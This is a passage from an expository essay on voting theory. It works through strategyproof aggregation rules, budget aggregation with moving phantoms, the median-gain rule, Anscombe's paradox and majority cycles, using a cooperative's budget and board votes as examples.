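2. Moving all the votes farther and farther in a suitable direction, and moving the outcome back by the same amount, gives in the limit a translation-equivariant rule whose ratio is no larger.
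3. A ratio below n − 1 bounds each member's influence. The better rule would have such a ratio, because the coordinate-wise median's is always below 2.
4. By rigidity, the simplified rule now takes a fixed rank on each axis.
5. Reversing an axis turns the third-lowest vote into the third-highest, for example, without changing the ratio. The coordinate-wise median lies inside the box whose corners are the outcomes of all these reversed rules. Because total distance is a convex function, the median's total is no larger than that of the worst corner, which contradicts the original assumption.

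Jia also cites Gravin and Jia (2025), who showed that for any number of members and dimensions, the coordinate-wise median's total distance is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the minimum. Their examples come arbitrarily close to this factor as the number of dimensions rises, so no smaller bound holds in every dimension. The standard bound had been √d in d dimensions. Jia's 2026 paper adds that no other family of deterministic strategyproof rules can guarantee a smaller factor for groups of every size in every dimension, even if some members' votes count for more than others'.

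In a group of four, giving one member an extra vote can help. Suppose the members want (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). On each axis, the ordered votes are 0, 0, 1 and 2. If the group always takes the lower of the two middle votes, the outcome is the origin, with a total distance of about 7.73. The total for (1, 1, 1) is about 5.20, so the ratio is about 1.49. If the rule instead counts one designated member's vote twice, each axis has five votes and a single middle vote. Jia proves that this rule's ratio is at most √2, or about 1.41, in any number of dimensions.

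This advantage disappears as groups grow. In any fixed number of dimensions, the best ratio any strategyproof rule can achieve approaches the coordinate-wise median's worst ratio over all group sizes. A large group therefore has little to gain in total distance by giving some members extra votes. But the theorem concerns only worst-case total distance, so a group that cares more about its worst-off member could still have good reason to choose another rule.

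### Budgets that do not add up

Budgets cause a different problem because the shares have to add up to 1. The cooperative's five votes on marketing, infrastructure and member benefits are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The median shares are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves a tenth of the money unspent.

Scaling the medians up by the same factor makes them sum to 1, but the resulting rule is not strategyproof. With honest votes, the scaled budget is about (0.333, 0.444, 0.222). If the third member reports (0.25, 0.55, 0.2) instead of their true ideal, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the scaled budget becomes about (0.294, 0.471, 0.235). The sum of absolute differences between the budget and that ideal falls from 0.111 to 0.071.

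Freeman and colleagues solve the problem with **moving phantoms**. They add n + 1 phantom votes to every category, in the same positions in each, and start them all at zero. Since the phantoms outnumber the real votes, every median is zero at first. The phantoms then move up towards 1 along paths the group has fixed in advance. The medians rise with them, and the process stops when the medians add up to 1.

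In the version that Freeman and colleagues call **independent markets**, the phantoms are at 0, x, 2x and so on up to nx, each capped at 1, and x gradually increases. The table shows how this works for the cooperative's budget.

| x | Marketing | Infrastructure | Benefits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

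The outcome is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The third, fourth and fifth members prefer it to the current equal split, so it would also pass a majority test, unlike the geometric median. The name comes from an equivalent description with a separate market for each category. Each market sells x units of a good, and each member has $1 to spend there. A member values a category's good at the share of the budget they want that category to have. The outcome is the list of market prices when x is just large enough for the prices to add up to $1.

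When distance is the sum of absolute differences, members cannot gain by influencing where the phantoms stop. Suppose a member misreports and the phantoms at first stay where they were. Each category's median then either stays the same or moves away from the member's ideal, for the same reason as on a line. Let D be the total of these moves. The medians may no longer add up to 1, but the error is at most D, and the phantoms correct it by moving all the medians in the same direction. This correction can bring the budget closer to the member's ideal by at most D, so the budget ends up no closer than it was before the misreport.

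The argument does not work for the straight-line distance used for budgets so far. Suppose two members want (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The independent markets mechanism gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If the first member reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the outcome becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The sum of absolute differences from that member's ideal stays at 0.2, but the straight-line distance falls from 0.141 to 0.122. A group that adopts moving phantoms to ensure that its members report truthfully therefore also assumes that those members measure budgets by absolute differences.

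### Efficiency against proportionality

Moving the phantoms from 0 to 1 one after another gives the **utilitarian rule**, which minimises the total of the absolute differences. For the cooperative, it also gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). But if three of the five members wanted to spend everything on marketing and two everything on benefits, the utilitarian rule would give the whole budget to marketing, while independent markets would divide it 60 to 40. Freeman and colleagues call a rule **proportional** if it always divides the money according to the share of members supporting each category when every member wants to fund only one.

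Independent markets can be inefficient. Brandt and colleagues give an example in which two members want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). The outcome is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the first category gets less than either member wants. The utilitarian rule gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which halves the sum of absolute differences between the outcome and each member's vote.

With only two categories, a group can avoid this conflict. Freeman and colleagues show that evenly spread phantoms give the only anonymous, continuous rule that is both strategyproof and proportional, and this rule is also efficient. For three or more categories, they prove that the utilitarian rule is the only efficient rule with moving phantoms, so no proportional rule of this kind is efficient. Brandt and colleagues then extended this result beyond phantoms, proving that no rule is efficient, strategyproof and proportional if members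 judge budgets by the sum of the absolute differences or by the largest difference.

A group that insists on honesty and proportionality may have to give up some efficiency. To measure the loss, *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) defines a member's utility as the overlap between the actual budget and the member's ideal, which is the amount of money spent as the member wants. Overlap ranks budgets in the same order as the sum of absolute differences. The largest possible total overlap can be up to n/(2√n − 1) times what a proportional rule achieves, and no proportional rule can guarantee a smaller factor for every group of n members.

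An example with nine members shows where this loss comes from. Suppose three want to fund only marketing, and the other six each want to fund only one project, different from everyone else's. Giving everything to marketing fully satisfies three members, so the total overlap is 3. A proportional budget gives marketing a third and each other project a ninth, for a total overlap of 3 × ⅓ + 6 × ⅑ ≈ 1.67. The first total is 1.8 times the second, which is exactly the bound for n = 9. With m categories and any number of members, the bound is (√m + 1)/2, or about 1.37 for three categories.

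Cembrano and colleagues also found a strategyproof rule, UtilProp, that meets both bounds. It moves the phantoms one at a time, as the utilitarian rule does, but stops them at 1, (n − 1)/n, (n − 2)/n and so on. For every set of votes, its total overlap is at least as large as that of any other proportional rule with moving phantoms. This is a good reason to prefer it to independent markets, although both rules give the same budget in the cooperative's example. Strategyproof rules without moving phantoms also exist, but Cembrano and colleagues report that none of those found so far is proportional. If money can only be spent in whole units, a median may be a fractional amount the group cannot spend. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) adapts the approach to such budgets, starting from the utilitarian and independent-markets rules.

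Proportionality in this sense is weak because it applies only when each member wants to fund just one category. Cembrano and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, **decomposability**, under which it must be possible to divide the budget into n equal parts, one for each member, so that each part funds only categories whose total funding is no more than that member wants. This also protects members who want to fund several categories, but no strategyproof rule that treats all categories alike can satisfy it.

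These conflicts depend on how members compare budgets. Brandt and colleagues also consider members who judge a budget by the category that gets the smallest fraction of what they want for it, so a member who wants 40% for a category and gets 10% has a utility of at most a quarter. For such members, choosing the budget with the largest product of utilities is efficient, strategyproof and proportional, and even a coalition cannot gain by misreporting.

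## What the rules do to majorities and minorities

Any change from the cooperative's current equal budget split makes at least one member worse off. The split lies inside the triangle formed by the ideal budgets of the first, second and fourth members, so any move away from it increases the distance to at least one of those ideals. The rules differ in which members lose and by how much.

### One budget, five outcomes

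The five members want to give marketing, infrastructure and benefits (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Suppose three of them must gain for a change to pass, with gains measured by straight-line distance. None of the five ideal budgets would then pass, because each gives the members a negative median gain (−0.067, −0.158, −0.067, −0.029 and −0.120, in the same order). The cooperative would keep the equal split if nobody proposed anything else.

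The table shows each member's gain when the group can choose any budget, rounded to three decimal places.

| Rule | Budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | (0.317, 0.440, 0.243) | −0.018 | −0.091 | +0.140 | −0.037 | +0.124 | −0.018 | 0.118 |
| Mean of the votes | (0.340, 0.400, 0.260) | +0.018 | −0.043 | +0.093 | −0.035 | +0.075 | 0.018 | 0.108 |
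| Largest distance | (0.350, 0.400, 0.250) | +0.029 | −0.039 | +0.094 | −0.049 | +0.072 | 0.029 | 0.106 |
| Independent markets | (0.300, 0.400, 0.300) | −0.029 | −0.067 | +0.075 | +0.022 | +0.082 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Median gain | (0.239, 0.439, 0.322) | −0.104 | −0.139 | +0.067 | +0.067 | +0.121 | 0.067 | 0.014 |

A majority prefers the mean to the equal split, and the mean achieves more than nine-tenths of the total gain achieved by the total-distance rule. When the largest distance is minimised, the fourth member, who starts closest to the equal split, loses more than any member loses under the mean.

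The median-gain rule is the hardest on the members who lose. Two members with ideal points a and b cannot both gain more than half of d(a, s) + d(b, s) − d(a, b). For the third and fourth members this limit is 0.067. The rule chooses the budget where they reach it, because the fifth member gains even more there and no other group of three can do as well. The first, third and fifth members come closest, with a limit of 0.059, which they reach at about (0.389, 0.411, 0.200). That budget has a total gain of 0.054, four times the winner's, but the rule rejects it because its median gain is 0.008 lower.

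Most of this loss in total gain comes from ranking proposals by their median gain, and very little from requiring a majority to gain. At (0.332, 0.428, 0.240), the first member gains 0.001, enough to form a majority with the third and fifth, and the total gain is 0.115. A cooperative that ranked proposals by total gain and still required a majority to gain could therefore achieve almost all of the possible total gain.

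Shapiro and Talmon report different scores for this example. They give a median gain of 0.171 for their compromise budget, which is nearly the mean, and 0.140 for the best of the members' own budgets. Neither figure follows from the votes they state. No budget can score above 0.067, and every member's own budget has a negative score. Their qualitative point still holds, because the cooperative does need a further proposal before it can change anything.

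### A majority against the majority's decisions

The median-gain rule can also reduce the total. Suppose five members choose a board from three candidates. Three digits represent each board, so 100 is the first candidate alone and 111 is all three. The votes are 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111, and the current board is 111. Each candidate has the support of three members, so a separate vote on each would keep the whole board. But the first three members each disagree with two of those three decisions.

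*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same votes to illustrate a paradox that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. A majority decides each issue, yet a majority of voters would prefer the outcome with every decision reversed.

| Proposed board | Gains of the five members | Median gain | Total distance |
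|---|---|---|---|
| 111 (current) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 110 | +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 7 |
| 100 | +2, 0, 0, −2, −2 | 0 | 8 |
| 000 | +1, +1, +1, −3, −3 | +1 | 9 |

The other boards of one or two people have the same median gains as those in the table. The empty board is therefore the only proposal that can pass, and the median-gain rule adopts it once somebody proposes it. All five members wanted at least one person on the board, but the group ends up with the outcome with the largest total distance.

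Committees under this distance form a median space, and the median of the five votes is 111. The median of the gains and the median of the votes can therefore lead to different outcomes even in a median space. Shapiro and Talmon support their rule partly by citing the median's special status in such spaces, but the theorems they rely on concern the median of the votes. The two medians lead to the same outcome on a line, but not necessarily when a group votes on several issues at once.

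Large majorities prevent the problem. Baharav and colleagues show that if at least three quarters of the voters agree with the majority's decision on every issue, no other proposal can beat the package of majority decisions. A voter who prefers a rival proposal agrees with the package on less than half of the issues where the two differ. If more than half the voters preferred the rival, average agreement with the package on these issues would be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, which contradicts the assumption. In the board example, agreement on each issue is only three fifths, so the result does not apply.

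Similar opinions can also prevent Anscombe's paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that the paradox cannot occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41.4% of the issues. In the example, the members who want 100 and 010 differ on two thirds of the issues, so the result does not apply.

Someone also has to find a proposal that beats the issue-by-issue majority outcome. This is easy with three candidates, but Bulteau et al. and Baharav et al. prove that deciding whether such a proposal exists is computationally hard in general. In a vote on many issues, the majority outcome may survive only because nobody finds a proposal that would defeat it.

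### When more than half the members agree exactly

A majority that agrees on one outcome is safe under both rules. Suppose m of the n members share the ideal point w, and m is more than half of n. Compare w with any other outcome y. Choosing y adds d(w, y) to the distance of each of the m members, and by the triangle inequality it reduces the distance of each of the others by at most d(w, y). The total distance at y is therefore larger than at w by at least

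(2m − n) · d(w, y),

which is positive. The total-distance rule must choose w.

Suppose that at least k members share the ideal point w, where k is more than half of n, and that w is not the status quo. Each of these members gains d(w, s) from w, so its score, the k-th largest gain, is at least d(w, s). Any other proposal gives them less than d(w, s). At most n − k other members could gain that much from it, which is fewer than k, so its score is below d(w, s). The median-gain rule therefore chooses w if it is proposed, and the members who want it propose it by voting. If w is already the status quo, fewer than k members can gain from any change, so w stays.

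Ranking by average gain always follows a majority that shares w, even without a support test. Each member of the majority gains d(w, s) and each of the others loses at most d(w, s), so the total gain exceeds the total loss. Shapiro and Talmon mistakenly write in an appendix that, without a support test, a minority that strongly preferred the status quo could outweigh the majority. Bulteau and colleagues had already used the triangle inequality to prove the result for budgets.

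The objection would be correct for squared distance. Suppose the commission is 20%, three members want 19% and two want 30%. A cut to 19% reduces the squared distance by 1 for each of the three and increases it by 21 for each of the other two.

The two rules can give different outcomes when a special majority is required. If four of five members must gain, three who share an ideal point can't force a change under the median-gain rule, but they still determine the outcome under the total-distance rule. They have this guarantee only if they agree exactly on the best outcome. If they agree only that a proposal is worse than the status quo, it can still win under the total-distance rule, as the geometric median of the budgets shows.

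### How a new supporter can defeat a proposal

A rule is monotonic if a winning proposal still wins when another member adopts it as their ideal point. The total-distance rule is monotonic in every metric space. Shapiro and Talmon prove that the median-gain rule is monotonic on a line when the number of members is odd and a bare majority is enough. It is not monotonic in a plane.

In the earlier triangle with sides of length 1, for example, three members have their ideal points at the corners A, B and C, and the status quo is on AB, 0.375 from A. When two members must gain, the winner is the point w on BC that is 0.375 from B, where the members at B and C gain 0.25 each. If the member at A now adopts w as their ideal point, they gain 0.545 from w, but the median gain is still 0.25. A proposal on BC that is 0.147 closer to B gives the new supporter and the member at B about 0.397 each, so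 it defeats w. The median gain rises because the move reduces the new supporter's large gain and increases the smaller gain of the member at B.

In this example, w would still win if only the members' ideal points could compete. Shapiro and Talmon describe a seven-member case in which w would not. The space has eight points: the status quo, w, a rival p, and the ideal points of five members. The sixth member wants p and the seventh wants w.

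| Member | Gain from w | Gain from p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −6 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 |

Four members must gain, so each option's score is its fourth-largest gain. This is 0.01 for w and −0.01 for p, so w wins. If the fourth member switches to w, their gain rises to 10 from w and to 5 from p. The fourth-largest gains are now the fifth member's, 0.02 from w and 0.1 from p, so the fourth member's switch to w makes p win.

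Shapiro and Talmon wrongly say that each of the other five ideal points has only one supporter. The fifth member's ideal point has three supporters before the switch and four after it, but its score afterwards is only 0.02, so p still wins.

They reply that monotonicity is the wrong test for their procedure, because members express support through new proposals as well as votes. A new proposal doesn't change the score of any other proposal, so either the current winner stays or the new proposal replaces it. They conclude that making a proposal can never harm the member who makes it, but this holds only if the member prefers the new proposal to the current winner. A member who gains 5 from the current winner and proposes a compromise worth 1 to them will be worse off if the compromise wins. They acknowledge this condition in another appendix, where they note that a rational member would propose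 only something better than the current winner.

With the condition added, the reply correctly shows that sensible members need not fear making proposals, but it doesn't help a campaigner who defeats w by persuading a colleague that w is ideal. Votes are sealed and fixed for the whole epoch, so nobody can exploit the failure by switching after the count, but members may still find such a result hard to accept.

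A member's pull on the geometric median depends only on direction, so moving a member's ideal point straight towards the winner, without reaching it, does not change the winner. This is an instance of Maskin monotonicity, which requires an outcome to keep winning as long as it does not fall in any member's ranking relative to any alternative. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, with three members, the geometric median is the only rule with this property that treats all members alike and all outcomes alike. Brady and Chambers (2015), in *Spatial implementation*, also show that a group can design a voting game whose equilibria produce the geometric median.

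### Majority consent or total welfare

The median gain and the total gain can have opposite signs. The geometric median of the budgets has a positive total gain and a negative median gain, while the empty board has a negative total gain and a positive median gain. Which rule is better depends on what a group thinks it owes the members who lose.

The case against the majority is strongest when its members have little at stake. Balinski and Laraki (2015), in *Majority Measures*, challenge majority rule even with only two candidates. They take up the political scientist Robert Dahl's requirement that an apathetic majority should not defeat an intense minority. If distance measures intensity, the vote for the empty board violates this requirement, since three members gain 1 each and two lose 3 each.

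Pivato (2015), in *Condorcet meets Bentham*, is more optimistic. He shows that if the members' utilities have a certain kind of statistical distribution, a Condorcet winner exists and maximises total utility. Under some plausible random processes, a large population will almost certainly meet this condition. This suggests that the conflict may be less serious in a national referendum than in a cooperative of five. But size alone is not enough, because the conflict would be just as severe if 3,000 members voted like the first three in the board example and 2,000 like the other two.

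Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, is more cautious about what a vote can reveal. He assumes that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1, and that a planner knows the average under the status quo and the share of people who vote for a proposal. The planner can never tell from this information whether the proposal would raise the average. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the welfare lost by making the wrong choice, should adopt the proposal if its share of the vote exceeds the average utility under the status quo. If the average is 0.7, the proposal needs more than 70% of the vote, because people who are already well off have little to gain and a lot to lose. Ordinary majority and supermajority thresholds take no account of how well off people already are.

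The same reasoning, applied to distance-based gains, leads back to majority rule. No member's gain or loss from a proposal p can exceed D = d(s, p). If a group knew only that a share x of its members would gain and the rest would lose, the average gain could be anywhere from −(1 − x)D to xD. Adopting p therefore has a lower maximum regret than rejecting it exactly when x is above one half. A simple majority is thus a sensible guide to welfare when the group knows only who would gain and who would lose.

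But a group that has collected ideal points and accepted a metric can calculate the total gain directly, so it does not need to infer it from a count of supporters. A group that doubts whether members' distances are comparable has a good reason to count supporters instead. Neither position supports ranking proposals by their median gain, which compares different members' distances and then ignores most of them.

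Shapiro and Talmon recommend the median gain to communities that want to prevent a minority from imposing its will. The support test already protects them from this, whichever score they use. In the board example, a group that required both a majority of gainers and a positive total would keep all three candidates.

Requiring majority support can increase the total distance from voters to the outcome. In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) measure this loss for yes-or-no issues by counting the matches between the outcome and the voters' opinions, which is equivalent to measuring total distance. With three issues, some outcome with majority support always has at least five sixths of the largest possible number of matches. With 999 issues, the guaranteed share is at least 68%, and in the worst cases they found, no outcome with majority support has more than about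 79%.

These guarantees don't carry over to a group with a status quo, because Fritsch and Wattenhofer count voters as supporters if they agree with an outcome on at least half the issues. By that definition, four of the five members support the board 110, which has eight matches against nine for 111, but only two members would gain if 110 replaced 111. A test against the status quo can also block a large improvement. If the group started with an empty board, appointing all three candidates would reduce the total distance from 9 to 6, but the proposal would fail because three members would each lose 1.

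## Whether comparison with the status quo prevents cycles

When a group adopts a proposal, that proposal becomes the status quo for the next decision. A series of changes, each with majority support, can then bring the group back to where it started. This can happen with three members at the corners of the triangle ABC, whose sides have length 1. They compare three outcomes: P is on AB, 0.375 from A; Q is on BC, 0.375 from B; and R is on CA, 0.375 from C.

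| Member | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The members at B and C prefer Q to P, those at C and A prefer R to Q, and those at A and B prefer P to R, which forms a **majority cycle**. Shapiro and Talmon claim that comparing every proposal with the status quo prevents such cycles.

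### When majority rule is stable

On a line, if an odd number of members each vote for the outcome closer to their ideal point, the group's choices cannot cycle. Outcome x beats y exactly when x is closer to the median ideal point, so every successful change reduces the distance to that point, and the group can never return to an outcome it has left.

In 1967, Charles Plott found that this stability rarely holds in more than one dimension. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar state his condition for stability exactly in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980). When an odd number of members have different ideal points and judge outcomes by straight-line distance, an outcome x is unbeaten only if it is one member's ideal point and the other members can be paired so that x lies directly between the two ideal points in each pair.

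In a plane, the proof uses median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points strictly on either side. If a median line misses x, more than half of the ideal points lie on that line or beyond it, and a short move from x straight towards the line brings the outcome closer to all of them. So x is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. As a line rotates about x, each ideal point it sweeps over changes sides, and the two sides stay balanced only if another point crosses in the opposite direction at the same moment. Every ideal point therefore needs a partner directly across x from it.

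The cooperative's five budgets nearly meet this condition. The third member's ideal, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), is directly between the first and fifth members' ideals but not between the second and fourth members'. The first, second and fourth members prefer (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to it. No other budget could meet the condition, so every possible budget loses to some other.

The pairing condition is not necessary when several members share an ideal point. If two of five members want x and the ideal points of the other three surround it, no move from x can attract all three, so x is unbeaten even though those three points are not paired. McKelvey and colleagues extend Plott's theorem to large electorates, modelled as a continuous distribution of voters. For x to be an equilibrium, every cone with its tip at x must contain the same share of voters as the opposite cone, and they conclude that equilibrium would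 be rare here too.

When an unbeaten outcome c does exist, majority rule with an odd number of members works in the plane as it does on a line. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) note in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that an outcome y then beats an outcome x exactly when y is closer to c than x is.

### From one outcome to almost any other

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if no outcome is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. He extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). The chain can end at an outcome that every member likes less than the starting point.

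For straight-line distance in a plane, the argument has four steps. It uses the **yolk**, the smallest circle that meets every median line.

1. If a median line misses x, every point between x and its mirror image in that line beats x.
2. If no outcome is unbeaten, the median lines do not all meet at one point. The yolk then has a positive radius r, and at least three median lines touch its edge.
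3. For any x, at least one of these lines has x and the yolk's centre on the same side. The mirror image of x in that line is farther from the centre than x is, so some outcome farther out beats x.
4. Repeating this takes the group as far out as anyone likes. An outcome beats any other that is more than 2r farther from the centre, so once the group is far enough away, it will vote directly for the chosen destination.

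In the triangle, the sides are median lines and the yolk is the inscribed circle, with a radius of about 0.289. Suppose the group starts at the triangle's centre, and each proposal lies just short of the current outcome's mirror image across one side. The two members at the ends of that side gain slightly, so the proposal passes. The table gives the distances that three such votes approach.

| Outcome | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
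|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| After reflection in AB | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.155 |
| After reflection in BC | 1.528 | 0.577 | 1.155 |
| After reflection in CA | 1.528 | 2.082 | 1.155 |

Three majority decisions have made every member much worse off.

Such a path requires someone who knows all the ideal points, and members who vote for tiny improvements without looking ahead. Feld and colleagues also show that when the yolk is small, moving far from the centre takes many votes. A single vote can move the outcome at most 2r farther from the centre, so a group that starts at the centre of this triangle needs at least 18 votes to get 10 units away.

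Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally puts the status quo to the vote last. As Feld and colleagues point out, the final winner must then beat the status quo, however the chair arranges the earlier votes. Comparison with the status quo therefore limits what a single agenda can achieve.

Comparison with the status quo gives less protection when a chair can make a new proposal after each vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that with three or more policy dimensions, such a chair can almost always obtain their own ideal point, exactly or approximately, even if the voters nearly agree and the chair's ideal is far from all of theirs. When the chair must fix the agenda in advance, the final policy stays near the initial one if the voters' ideal points are close together.

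### What the cycle-immunity theorem proves

Shapiro and Talmon's theorem applies to any metric space, any required share of at least one half, and any way of scoring the members' gains. It states that each round has either one winner or none, and that "No cycling among proposals is possible".

The theorem holds because the votes and the status quo are fixed within a round, which gives each proposal a single score. A finite list of scores has a maximum, and the scores cannot cycle because if Q scores more than P and R scores more than Q, then R scores more than P. Later rounds of the same epoch use the same votes and status quo, so the theorem applies to the whole epoch.

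Any rule that gives each outcome a fixed score has this property, including a simple count of first choices. The majority cycle still exists, but the rule does not use it. If P is the status quo and two members must gain, Q scores 0.25 and R scores −0.25, so the group adopts Q. The members at C and A both prefer R to Q, but that preference has no effect until Q becomes the status quo.

In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon had already used the status quo to break cycles. They first discard every proposal that does not beat the status quo. If one of the remaining proposals beats all the others, the group adopts it. Otherwise, they suggest that the group could keep the status quo, adopt the remaining proposal with the largest majority over the status quo, or adopt the one closest to it. Keeping the status quo is the most cautious choice, but it can leave a group with an outcome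 that every member ranks last.

The members can carry out this method by a show of hands. They adapt a procedure that Ramon Llull described in 1299, in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. The final winner then faces every proposal it has not yet met, which reveals any cycle.

None of these options prevents a cycle over successive decisions. If only P, Q and R are available and P is the status quo, Q is the only proposal that beats it, so every version adopts Q. The next decision adopts R, and the one after that returns to P. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* acknowledges that a sequence of decisions might not converge, but its example is a single voter whose ranking changes with the current state. In the triangle, the decisions fail to converge even though nobody's preferences change.

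### Going round in circles

The median-gain rule follows this cycle even when the members can choose any point in the plane. With k = 2, the best proposal from P is Q, as calculated earlier, and by symmetry the next two are R and P.

| Decision | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q to R | +0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
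| R to P | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The median gains add up to 0.75, but after three decisions nobody has gained anything. The theorem does not rule this out, because each adoption changes the status quo and therefore every score.

The starting point was not specially chosen to produce a cycle. Suppose the status quo is on a side of the triangle, at a distance a of less than ½ from the nearer corner. The next outcome is on the next side, and its distance from the nearer corner is

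1 − ½a − ½√(1 − a + a²).

Each decision at least halves the difference between this distance and 0.375. From any other starting point, the group reaches such a position within a few decisions. So if somebody always proposes the best compromise, the group always approaches this cycle or the same cycle in the opposite direction. In this example, the better proposals cause the instability. If the members proposed only their own ideal points, P would survive, because none of the three corners has a positive score.

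The cooperative has the same problem. Suppose it starts from the equal split, requires three of its five members to gain, and always adopts the budget with the highest median gain. It first adopts (0.239, 0.439, 0.322), as before, and then (0.345, 0.432, 0.223). From the third decision on, its budgets get closer and closer to a repeating cycle of the following three.

| Current budget | Next budget | Members who gain | Median gain |
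|---|---|---|---|
| (0.283, 0.483, 0.234) | (0.317, 0.361, 0.322) | 1, 2 and 4 | 0.058 |
| (0.317, 0.361, 0.322) | (0.373, 0.427, 0.200) | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.048 |
| (0.373, 0.427, 0.200) | (0.283, 0.483, 0.234) | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.062 |

Each decision moves between 9% and 12% of the money, although no member has changed their mind. The choice of committee can cycle too. A majority replaced the board of three candidates with an empty board, but three further decisions can bring the original board back if ties are broken in a particular way.

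### What stops a cycle

Gains from successive decisions add up. If a member gains 2 when the group moves from s to p and 3 when it moves from p to q, the outcome ends up 5 closer to that member's ideal. A full cycle returns the group to where it started, so each member's gains add up to zero, and so does the group's total. A rule that accepts a change only if the total gain is positive can therefore never complete a cycle.

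Every change under such a rule lowers the total distance to the ideal points, and this total does not depend on the status quo. The argument works in every metric space, even if the group requires k members to gain, as in the version of Shapiro and Talmon's rule that ranks proposals by average gain.

In the triangle, this version moves from P to the centre. The members at B and C gain 0.048 and 0.298, the member at A loses 0.202, and the total distance falls from 1.875 to 1.732, the smallest possible. The group then stays there because the rule blocks a change that a majority wants. The members at A and B would each gain 0.077 from a move to the midpoint of AB, but the member at C would lose 0.289.

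Unanimity similarly prevents cycles, because every change reduces every member's distance. But it also blocks most changes. In the triangle, no move from a point inside it or on its edges would benefit all three members.

On a line, the median-gain rule settles after one decision if k is more than half of n. It selects the median of the status quo and two fixed votes. The new status quo lies between those votes or at one of them, so the next decision leaves it in place. A rule that ignores the status quo, such as the ordinary coordinate-wise median, also settles after one decision, because the same votes always give the same outcome.

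A group could keep the median gain and still avoid cycles by measuring every later proposal from the original status quo. The scores would then stay fixed, so the argument behind the cycle-immunity theorem would cover the whole series of decisions. In the triangle, the group would move from P to Q and stop, since no outcome scores higher than Q when gains are measured from P. But the members' consent would refer to an outcome no longer in force, and a majority that wanted to leave Q could not.

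All these arguments assume a fixed membership. Shapiro and Talmon let a community amend its own list of members, and Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, show that this can also create instability. In their model, members vote on who may vote, and each prefers the electorate whose collective choice is closest to their own ideal. On a line, no change of electorate can win if the group always chooses the median. In two or more dimensions, every rule that respects unanimous agreement allows some electorates to be replaced by majority vote. For a rule that chooses the centre of the yolk, they construct cycles of every length.

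### What larger majorities guarantee

Cycles are harder to form when more members must agree to a change. The **Nakamura number** is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If any k of n members can make a change, the Nakamura number is n/(n − k), rounded up. In a group of five, it is 3 when three members must agree and 5 when four must agree.

No cycle can have fewer outcomes than the Nakamura number. Each step needs a winning coalition, and if there were fewer steps than this number, the coalitions would all share at least one member. That member would have to gain at every step, which is impossible if the group ends up where it began. The argument does not depend on distances, so it applies to candidates and texts as well as budgets.

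Longer cycles can survive even a high threshold. Suppose five members rank five outcomes as follows:

- a, b, c, d, e
- b, c, d, e, a
- c, d, e, a, b
- d, e, a, b, c
- e, a, b, c, d

Four of the five members prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and so on round to e, which four prefer to a. If these are the only outcomes available and a change must benefit four members to pass, exactly one change can pass at each stage, and the group cycles forever. Members who rank outcomes by distance can have these preferences. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel, 2024) cites a result by Bogomolnaia and Laslier that any rankings of five outcomes can be represented by straight-line distance in four dimensions, which is the number of dimensions in a budget with five categories.

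With fewer dimensions, a high enough threshold does guarantee stability. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, under standard conditions, an unbeatable outcome exists in d dimensions if a change requires more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. That threshold is one half on a line, two thirds in a plane and four fifths in four dimensions.

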